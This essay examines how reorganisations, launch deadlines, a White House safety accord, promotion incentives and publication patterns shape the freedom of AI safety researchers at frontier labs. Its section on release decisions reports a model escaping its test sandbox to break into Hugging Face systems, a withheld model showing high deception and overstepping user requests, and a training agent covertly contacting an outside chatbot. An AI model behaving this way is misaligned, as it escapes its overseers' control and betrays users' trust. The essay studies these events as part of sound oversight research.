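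When AGI Readiness closed, its economists joined OpenAI's new chief economist, so their part of the work kept a manager and a recognised purpose. The other members went to several teams, and it isn't clear what happened to their projects. After Mission Alignment closed, Achiam wrote that he would study how the world will change in response to AI, but he had left OpenAI by August, about six months later. If nobody took over that research, it ended without OpenAI having to reject it.

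Tests that the company needs before a release seem to survive these changes well. This is because OpenAI's rules require safeguards when a model crosses certain thresholds, and the company can't know that a model has crossed one unless someone runs the tests. Long-range research isn't tied to a release in this way. On this evidence, the companies are probably right that safety testing can continue without a single team, though the critics are probably also right that less urgent work is more at risk. Only a few cases support the critics' view, and Superalignment's leaders left when the team closed, so it is hard to say which did more damage to the programme.

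A better test would compare a team's projects just before a transfer with the same people's projects a year later, noting who proposed each one. A company could do this quickly from its own records, but none of the companies in the table seems to have published such a comparison.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI company xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company is supposed to have an internal safety team by the end of 2026, regardless of earlier reorganisations. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

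*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An outside auditor should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved.

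The original document had no dates. In December the companies and the government agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- **December 31, 2026:** form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

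Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no new legal requirement, and a company that missed the deadline would face embarrassment at most. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the companies and the government have not yet fully defined which "key areas" the controls must monitor.

The internal team's job is closer to auditing than to research. Its members will check controls other people designed against standards the company sets. They may have plenty of operational autonomy in how they check, but the Accord already defines their problem. This arrangement is compatible with what OpenAI did in July. Subject leads in different groups could run the controls while a small central team checked their work, and long-range research could still lack a team of its own.

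A company could also meet the deadline without hiring anyone. If it has 20 safety researchers and moves five of them to the new team, it can truthfully announce that it has created a safety team, but only 15 people are still free to do other safety research. If it hires five auditors instead, all 20 remain free to do that research. As Mascellino and Stan describe them, the commitments set no minimum size, budget, share of compute or duration for the team. They also don't give researchers any time for their own projects.

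The Accord might still help Leila if her pilot shows that a model has learned to cheat in ways the company's monitoring misses. She can then take the result to a team responsible for getting the problem fixed, and that team can report to the board. At present she has to convince the lead of the training team. But she would need the result first, and nothing in the Accord would get her the six months or the chips to produce it.

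## What release decisions show about product pressure

A launch date can limit safety researchers by shortening the time they have to test the model about to be released, and by drawing them away from long-range questions to problems in the next model. Both can happen without anyone refusing a proposal. There is much better evidence of shortened tests, because staff complain to journalists about them, while hardly anyone outside a company would notice that a six-month study had taken a year.

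### How a launch date reduces discretion

In her second project, Leila tests whether a new model could help a novice break into a hospital's network. The first test finds nothing alarming, but she notices that the model stopped at a step that should have been easy for it. She wants to give it better tools and try again. If each round of testing, reading the results and redesigning the test takes five days, she has time for about 36 rounds in six months but only one in a week. In that week, she can run the test she prepared but can't revise it in response to the results. She is still in charge of the test, and nobody checks her steps, but she has lost most of her operational autonomy.

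Pressure to work on the next model takes effect more slowly. Suppose the company releases six models a year, evenly spaced, and each launch takes three weeks of Leila's time, plus a week to pick up her study of cheating where she left it. That takes 24 weeks a year and leaves 28 for the study. If the study needs 26 weeks of work, it will take about 48 weeks to finish, and she will always have less than five weeks in a row to work on it. With three releases a year, it would take about 34 weeks.

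Her manager approved the study and hasn't changed his mind. But after a year like that, Leila will probably start choosing questions she can answer in a month, or questions about the next model, since she is already working on it. She would be giving up strategic autonomy even though no one asked her to.

Launch work can be useful for research. The next model's problems may be the ones most worth studying, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned to current models for research reasons. Launch work also gives a researcher an early look at a model she might otherwise wait months to use.

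### Tests before GPT-4o and after

The best-documented case of shortened testing is OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that testers had fitted a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into one week, despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

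A member of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, told the newspaper that a week was enough for the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

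The two sides therefore agree about the week but disagree about whether it did harm. The employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of them told the newspaper that the tests had missed a specific danger. They complained that the company had treated its new testing procedure as an afterthought.

The Preparedness team had some freedom to prepare for the tests. It did practice runs before the model was ready and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who recommend safeguards, that they would have little time to study the results. In April, a team member had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o.

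The plan was a sensible way to protect users. It let the testers affect which version came out but gave them no way to postpone the launch.

GPT-4o may not have been unusual. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI that February, before these tests, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Its sources were eight people familiar with the testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Some researchers also said that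 the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

When a reporter later asked OpenAI about this, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. The framework's rules about safeguards only partly address the concerns of people who say they need more than a few days.

The contrast between six months and a week probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was a large step up from earlier models, while a later release may differ little from one the company has already tested. Computers can also run many standard tests in hours. Short deadlines most affect tests that need people, such as watching novices attempt a task with and without the model's help, and tests that a researcher invents after seeing something odd. A company could therefore run more tests than ever while giving its testers less say in what to test.

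According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 that April before their safety reports came out. A late report can mean that the staff who write up the results are also under pressure from the launch schedule, though it doesn't prove that the testing was late.

### When safety concerns held up a release

OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed or restricted products because of safety concerns. In the summer of 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first openly downloadable model in years, for the second time. According to Samaa TV, he said the company needed more safety tests because once people have a model's weights, "they can't be pulled back". In April 2026, Anthropic did not release its Claude Mythos Preview model broadly because hackers might misuse it, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*.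 A month earlier, OpenAI had shelved an erotic feature for ChatGPT after staff objected, though The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that investors objected too.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a different OpenAI model escaped its closed environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

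OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra did reach the critical threshold but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, at first only to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release came 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

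OpenAI's written rules require safeguards for a model at the critical threshold, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The people who tested Astra had to show that its hacking ability might reach that threshold, but because of the rule they didn't have to persuade anyone that hacking mattered.

On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, over concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Jain also described high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond what users had asked without checking first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI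 Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Outside pressure can also delay a launch. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

| Model | What happened | Who decided, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Launched after one week of tests for severe risks | OpenAI's leaders, who set the date |
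| OpenAI's open model, summer 2025 | Postponed for more tests | Altman announced it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kept from broad release | Anthropic, with no individual named |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Request for a staggered release | The US government asked OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Slowed, then released with limits | OpenAI, applying its own written threshold |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Withheld before a planned October launch | Jain explained it, after researchers raised concerns |

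### Who could have said no

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a researcher could stop a launch on her own authority. At OpenAI, even the Safety Advisory Group can only advise the company's leaders. Under the programme in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires a safety review before its staff use a model in their work and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Jain spoke for the company about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it isn't clear whether she could have withheld the model if Altman had wanted to release it.

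Researchers may still have had real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, if leaders accepted their findings. The best evidence would be a case in which leaders wanted to launch a model but gave in because of a researcher's finding. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI had already planned its launch. But the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI's leaders were probably already receptive to what the researchers told them. The same finding might have had less effect in April 2024.

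Staff seem to have clearer power over a training run than over a launch. OpenAI now monitors its advanced models during training and sends serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects these teams to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In practice, pausing can take longer. On September 20, an AI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

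Someone who designs a required test may also have considerable influence. When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model had needed to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it in their own work. Whoever wrote that evaluation helped decide what counted as safe enough, although senior people could presumably change the pass mark.

Companies announce their own delays, which make them look responsible, while anonymous staff describe the rushed tests. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes, so they had investors as well as regulators to reassure. Neither companies nor anonymous staff would be likely to mention a launch in which testers asked for two more weeks and got them.

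### Promises to pause alone

A researcher's findings have more influence if the company has promised in advance to act on them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published rules on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The policy used to commit Anthropic to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its rivals did, but version 3 dropped that commitment.

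In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed this change among his reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the list and Dario Amodei's reply. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker set of rules that Anthropic had written, which he said placed no binding limits on how the company uses models internally.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He also listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and the delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several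 of them.

Much of this dispute depends on what rivals would do. Say that a pause is worth 2 to a company if its rivals also pause, and costs it 3 if they don't. If p is the probability that they follow, the company gains on average when

2p − 3(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 0.6. A company without a fixed commitment can wait until it has a better idea of p. The trouble is that it will be making that judgement just when a pause would be most expensive, and it can easily persuade itself that nobody would follow. A firm promise might also raise p, because rivals would have less to fear from pausing if they knew that Anthropic would stop too. And the calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, which is the main reason to pause in the first place.

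OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Since April 2025, its framework has let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it says its own safeguards would remain more protective. In 2026, OpenAI said it would work for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. It has argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, after resignations and warnings from former researchers, Altman told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

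OpenAI paused some of its training alone in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. This shows that a leading company can stop without an agreement. But most of the affected training resumed after two weeks, so the pause is weak evidence that a company would stop alone for six months.

A firm commitment affects testers mainly by changing the burden of proof. If a company can't release a model until someone has shown that the risks are under control, testers have a strong claim to more time and chips. If its leaders can decide that the available evidence is enough, a single week of tests is easier to defend. But a strict rule also gives leaders a reason to prefer tests that a model is likely to pass, and they may take more interest in how testers design them.

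### Influence over a launch and freedom to choose research

Someone who can delay a launch may have no say over what she studies. The people who tested Astra for hacking ability were working on a problem that OpenAI's framework had already defined, and their results changed the company's plans within weeks. In Bailyn's terms, they may have had a lot of operational autonomy but little strategic autonomy. Another researcher might spend five years on a question she chose herself and have no part in release decisions.

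Events at OpenAI in 2026 also suggest that a delay for safety reasons can narrow researchers' choices much as a launch does. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety in August. The work OpenAI described was mostly about its current and upcoming models. Staff hardened the systems that contain them, extended monitoring, and applied existing alignment methods to more stages of training. A safety researcher might well have chosen this urgent work herself, but the agenda was set from the top and left longer-range questions aside.

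OpenAI attributed Astra's better behaviour partly to several long-running alignment projects, so some people had evidently been able to keep working on a problem for some time. The company didn't say who had chosen those projects.

The pauses also affected experiments directly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and a significant number of those involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August. It moved safety and alignment jobs to the new, more secure systems first, which gave those researchers an advantage over their colleagues. But the monitoring used extra compute, equal to about 20% of what the monitored models needed to run. When the company restarted its large training run on August 28, it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped both training and evaluation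 of its most capable models, so people who wanted to test those models had to wait.

Anthropic made a similar choice when it stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing security breaches of its own on July 30, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That was a reasonable precaution if the tests were causing harm, but it also stopped researchers from measuring one of the dangers they were there to study.

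Leila's study of cheating would have been hard to do at either company that summer. She wants to train a capable model to misbehave, and the training run would be small by the company's standards and of no use to the next release. A security team would have good reason to put it near the end of its queue, even if her manager had just persuaded the company's leaders to delay a launch because of something she found.

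## What interviews and surveys say about promotion and support

Launches could take up half a year of Leila's time, and she would still have to explain at her performance review what she had achieved. Her manager's assessment will affect her pay, her chances of leading a project and what she is willing to propose next. Outsiders can't see such reviews, but thousands of technology workers have told researchers what support and rewards they get for work like hers. Most of this evidence comes from responsible AI practitioners and the engineers and product managers who work with them.

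Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They read all of the papers without help from AI. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants each, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore a good guide to what people say about their jobs, but a weaker one to how common each experience is or what causes it. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though this doesn't seem to have softened their criticism of large companies.

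### Staff, time and money

More than 120 of the papers, about three-quarters, report that companies give responsible AI less support than they give to building and releasing AI systems. The share of companies that do this could differ, because the figure counts papers and researchers may choose this subject expecting to find problems. Still, the complaint appears in both the earliest and the latest studies.

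Deng and colleagues found that senior managers tend to assign new staff to products and models, and that the engineers who could run fairness tests are usually busy with other work. Responsible AI staff compensate by doing work outside their own jobs, which many studies link to burnout. For example, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners went beyond their job descriptions to explain abstract ideas about fairness to colleagues in other roles and to agree with them on what a test should show.

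Product teams set practitioners' schedules and budgets, and some practitioners said they had time for only a superficial check. Managers were more likely to object when the work would cost money or delay a launch. In several studies, people said that colleagues had avoided responsible AI and chosen projects with better resources. Companies didn't have to forbid those colleagues from working on responsible AI, so they could truthfully say that the colleagues had chosen their own work.

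Start-ups generally offer even less support than large companies. Their staff often see the value of testing for bias, but the business may not survive long enough to benefit, and few start-ups have a team for it. Large companies are more likely to have one, although its members still need other people's cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to classify because they have more money than most large companies but release products at the pace of a start-up.

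Conditions have improved in some ways. Since 2023, studies have described routine fairness testing at companies and more jobs devoted to responsible AI. In one of the better comparisons, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said that people around them now took AI ethics more seriously. But studies from 2024 and 2025 still report large staffing gaps between responsible AI teams and the teams that build the models.

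### Work that doesn't count at review time

Among the older studies, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detail about performance reviews. In late 2019, the researchers interviewed 26 people, from 19 organisations, whose work on responsible AI directly affected products. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and one interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model that was about to go into use.

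These volunteers resemble the bootleggers at Neptune, but they had less chance of a reward because finding bias gave managers a reason to delay a product, while a bootlegger could offer them a new one.

The other 15 interviewees had official roles, and most of them said they could shape those roles themselves. This freedom probably existed partly because the jobs were new and nobody had decided what they were for. People who define their own jobs also have to persuade reviewers that the work is worth doing. Being able to shape a role did not necessarily bring authority over results. When asked about autonomy, a data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team said that "more senior people are making the decisions".

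Most of the 26 participants said that their companies had no measure that captured the effect of their work. Those on product teams had to describe it in terms of clicks, new users or how many customers left. Some also said that their companies rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. This is a poor incentive for safety, because the best remedy may be very simple. Several people in a later study described problems that the company could have solved by not using AI for the feature, but an engineer probably wouldn't be promoted for that solution.

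Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. One said, "I get paid to go fast," and explained that competitors released something every week. Another said that overloaded teams first drop whatever isn't part of an official process, however much they care about it. Many participants therefore liked the idea of a fairness checklist, which would make the work official and give them a reason to raise a problem without seeming difficult.

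Some participants also saw a risk that if managers rewarded a team for completing a checklist, the team might do only the minimum needed to tick each box. One said that product managers already had incentives to look as if they had done the right thing.

Deng and colleagues report that good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets, which was rare before 2023, and that this keeps people working at a laborious task. But practitioners in recent studies fear that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise. A target gives them a reason to write the report, but they may still have no reason to look for findings that would be awkward to include.

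### When success is a harm that didn't happen

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics. One of them, whom they call James, had been an intern at a large company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team was supposed to show that slowing the spread of some content would save the company more than it cost. To do that, the team had to prove that the platform would otherwise cause a particular harm. James never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before.

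A performance review presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose a company launches six models a year, and each has a 4% chance of causing a serious incident. Leila's work, if it is any good, halves that chance. Her reviewer can't tell whether it is any good, and begins by giving it a probability of 50%. The chance of a year without an incident is

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89 if her work is good, and 0.96⁶ ≈ 0.78 if it makes no difference.

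After a year without an incident, the reviewer should think that her work is good with a probability of

0.89 / (0.89 + 0.78) ≈ 0.53.

At this rate, the reviewer would need about 18 years without an incident to become 90% confident. A single year with an incident would have a much larger effect than a year without one, lowering the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 34%, even though good work would still leave an 11% chance of an incident every year. By contrast, a colleague who adds a feature may have a clear result in two weeks by comparing users who have it with users who don't.

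A sensible reviewer would look for better evidence than the absence of disasters. If Leila had built a filter, the reviewer could check its logs to see how many attacks it had blocked. But relying on what can be counted will favour some kinds of safety work over others. If one researcher finds ten flaws in a finished model, and another helps the training team avoid eight of the ten, leaving only two to find, the second has probably done more good but will have less evidence of it.

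Some safety researchers hardly have this problem. Someone who tests whether a model could help a novice attack a hospital will have a finished report either way. Leila, who studies cheating, has the problem to some degree. If she finds that training has taught a model to hide its cheating, everyone will see why the study mattered. If she finds nothing, she may have shown that the company's training method is safer than she feared, or only that her experiment was too small to detect hidden cheating. A cautious researcher in her position would choose a question likely to produce a positive result, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict.

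A researcher's safety work can also depend on how other people's performance is reviewed. Ali and colleagues argue that product staff risk their promotions if they miss a launch date to look into an ethical concern, because companies judge them mainly by launches and a few headline figures such as revenue or monthly users. An ethics worker they call Dave recalled early advice that getting the chief executive to add fairness to those figures would change everything. In Leila's case, the lead of the training team may agree that her study is important and still decline to help, because helping would not improve his own review.

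The interviewees' work also suffered when the company reorganised. James had three bosses in three months. A new manager wouldn't know which problems a researcher had prevented, or which failed experiments had saved the team from a mistake, unless someone had written it down.

How well teams know their company's ethics staff matters for the same reason. People who don't know that an ethics team exists can't give it credit when asked to assess a colleague's work. Ali and colleagues asked ten personal contacts, all product managers at large technology firms, whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample is far too small to support a general claim, and the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that awareness has grown since.

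Ali and her co-authors didn't observe promotion decisions, so none of this proves that launches and metrics keep safety staff from being promoted. Their conclusion combines what interviewees said about metrics with a reasonable inference about careers. That conclusion fits the lower ratings researchers on long projects received at Neptune, but Neptune didn't make AI.

### The personal risk of raising concerns

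A researcher who needs a good performance review may hesitate to tell her company that a launch is unsafe. Some participants in the checklist study wanted to argue harder for fairness but worried about their careers. One described a panel where senior employees told a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about the consequences. The participant thought this was easy for senior people to say. Another, who often raised problems, had come to feel like an "annoying squeaky wheel".

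Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem just before or after a launch, and he felt that "there were really no protections in place for me". He also thought people in such jobs often weren't senior enough to be deciding whether to stop a product. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said the pressure was worse for colleagues from marginalised backgrounds, who often cared most about the work and met more hostility when they spoke up.

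*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) covers software work in general, not just AI. In 2022, the researchers surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns they had had at work. What people felt able to do often depended on money. One interviewee found it easier to act because he had life insurance money from his father's death and didn't need the salary. Another pointed out that workers whose visas depend on their jobs have very little time to find another job before they have to leave the country. A third said that his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work he had objected to.

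Managers' reactions depended heavily on the concern. When one engineer reported an error that affected simulations of construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a mistake in its data. People who objected to an intentional feature had a harder time, and those who objected to the whole business saw little point in saying so. One man who had worked for a payday lender said that objecting would in effect have meant asking the founders to close the company.

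Safety researchers probably face a similar range of reactions. A company will thank Leila for reporting that a detector has stopped working. It may argue with her if she says a launch should wait, and she would be in a much weaker position if she thought the company shouldn't be training such capable models at all. Being free to raise small problems is therefore little evidence that she is free to raise large ones.

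The people in the Widder study volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how many software engineers have them. A research firm's larger 2024 survey gives a rough idea. More than half of the 421 developers surveyed said they had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Some of them may not have objected at the time, and the figure doesn't show what happened to those who did.

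Fear may also have affected who talked to researchers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed declined to be recorded. The sample may therefore be missing the most frightened people, but it may also be missing contented people who saw no reason to take part.

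Some AI companies have since promised to protect staff who speak up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on the commitments in their published safety rules, and gave Anthropic 90% for encouraging staff to speak up. Anthropic had committed to letting employees report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, to protecting them from retaliation, and to sending the board complaints about the officer in charge of the policy. It had also promised not to impose agreements that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

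These promises address much of what worried Dave. They would help Leila report that the company had skipped a test its policy required, but they would help less if she thought the policy covered the wrong risks, because she would have no breach to report. She would also struggle to stay anonymous if she were the only person studying how models hide their cheating. The score is based on what the company wrote down, so it doesn't measure whether employees trust the process enough to use it.

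### Titles, chips and shares

Companies such as Google and Meta assign engineers and researchers numbered levels, and a promotion to the next level normally brings more pay and responsibility. OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", regardless of seniority. There, Leila would have no higher title to work towards and perhaps less reason to put launch work ahead of her study.

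But a promotion also brings money, status and a say in what other people do, and a company can give people all of these without changing their titles. It can keep pay grades that outsiders don't see, and it can choose project leads, who decide what several other people work on.

Compute seems to be one of the most valuable rewards at OpenAI. If the research groups' main bets mostly concern the next product, Leila has a good reason to propose a project that fits them, whatever her title. Seeking compute could even make her more impatient for results than seeking a promotion would. A promotion committee might consider her work once or twice a year, but in late 2025 OpenAI's research leaders were ranking projects far more often. A project with nothing to show after eight weeks might survive an annual review more easily than several of these rankings.

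Flat titles may also make personal influence more important. Ali and colleagues draw on earlier research about Silicon Valley companies, which found that people in flatter organisations make decisions more through discussion and persuasion than through rank. Their own interviewees spent much of their time discussing and persuading. Before presenting results to a product team, Dave would find out which members had the most influence and make sure they attended. Another interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

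A newcomer with strong evidence could benefit from such a system because nobody can dismiss her merely for being junior, but she could also do badly because she won't yet know whom to persuade. A formal ladder would at least let her read the criteria for the next level. Someone with access to a company's records could see which effect was larger by comparing pay, compute and project leadership among people with the same title on safety and capability teams.

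Shares give researchers a different incentive, because they reward the success of the whole company. Suppose Leila owns shares worth $2 million, and she has found a problem that would delay a launch and reduce the company's value by 1%. Reporting it would cost her $20,000. If the delay would also prevent a failure that would cut the company's value by 30%, she gains on average by reporting the problem as long as she thinks the chance of that failure is more than

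1% / 30% ≈ 3.3%.

Shares therefore give her a reason to prevent disasters that would be expensive for the company, but not harm to other people that would never affect the share price. Most researchers' findings wouldn't change the company's value by anything close to 1%, so shares probably influence their choice of project less than compute and their managers' opinions do.

Company shares may affect whether a researcher speaks up. Companies usually hand over shares in instalments over several years, and an employee who leaves early gives up the rest, so a researcher who is still owed a large instalment has a reason to avoid a quarrel. Shares that she already owns and can sell have the opposite effect because they make her less dependent on her salary, much as life insurance money did for an engineer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed. A researcher whose grant makes her cautious in her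 first year could therefore be quite independent by her fifth.

### How much applies to alignment researchers

Few of the people in these studies do long-range alignment research at a company that builds the most capable models. Rakova and colleagues excluded people whose job was only research. Most of the studies in the 2026 review concern older systems that make predictions, such as who will repay a loan, and the review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that researchers still need to study.

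The findings probably apply best to people who build product safeguards at those companies, because they too depend on a product team's cooperation and work to its launch dates. Alignment researchers, by contrast, were hired to do safety work, so they don't have to volunteer for it. Their managers are often researchers, who can recognise a good experiment even if it earns nothing. Rival companies also want to hire them, so losing a job should frighten them less, unless a visa or a large block of unvested shares depends on staying.

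Leaders at these companies may also be easier to talk to about risk. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers in universities and at frontier AI companies about the possibility that AI will take over AI research. All the company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed this possibility. One was impressed that leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. By contrast, many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in 2019 said responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" at work.

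This is encouraging, but the two studies asked about different subjects, and the company researchers also described massive commercial incentives to develop AI quickly. Leaders can discuss a danger at length without allocating any computing power to study it. The junior designers in the checklist study also had senior colleagues who talked about ethics, but they still worried about their careers.

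For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. About 71% of the survey respondents worked at universities, and only one interviewee worked in industry. The survey covered research with human participants, such as experiments on how chatbots affect their users, and didn't ask about promotion. Respondents said the main obstacles to such research were a lack of time, money and participants. A researcher who leaves a company because she can't get resources may therefore have similar trouble at a university, even if nobody there tells her what to work on.

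The four main interview studies didn't measure promotion rates either; they recorded what people said about their prospects. An AI company could use its own records to compare how often safety staff and their colleagues are promoted, although one year of data might not be enough to show a difference. Suppose a company promotes 20% of its technical staff each year and has 50 safety researchers. About ten of them would be promoted if their chances were the same as everyone else's, and about five if their chances were half as good. But even with equal chances, five or fewer would be promoted in roughly one year in 20.

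Several years of figures would be more convincing, especially if the company compared people with similar experience. Even then, equal promotion rates wouldn't prove that the review process left safety researchers free to choose their work. They might be promoted as often as their colleagues because they had already dropped studies like Leila's for projects that a promotion committee could count.

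## What publication records and publication rules show

Promotion committees and people outside the company can both count a safety researcher's papers. Several groups have collected AI companies' papers and sorted them by subject to see what the companies' researchers work on. But a paper appears only if someone proposes the work, gets the resources, finishes it and gets it past the company's reviewers. If a subject has few papers, we can't tell from the count which of these steps is responsible.

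### What the companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They assigned each of the 80 papers they found to the category that fitted it best.

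| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty of AI systems | 3 | 4% |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | 3% |
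| Models made to misbehave so that people can study them | 1 | 1% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
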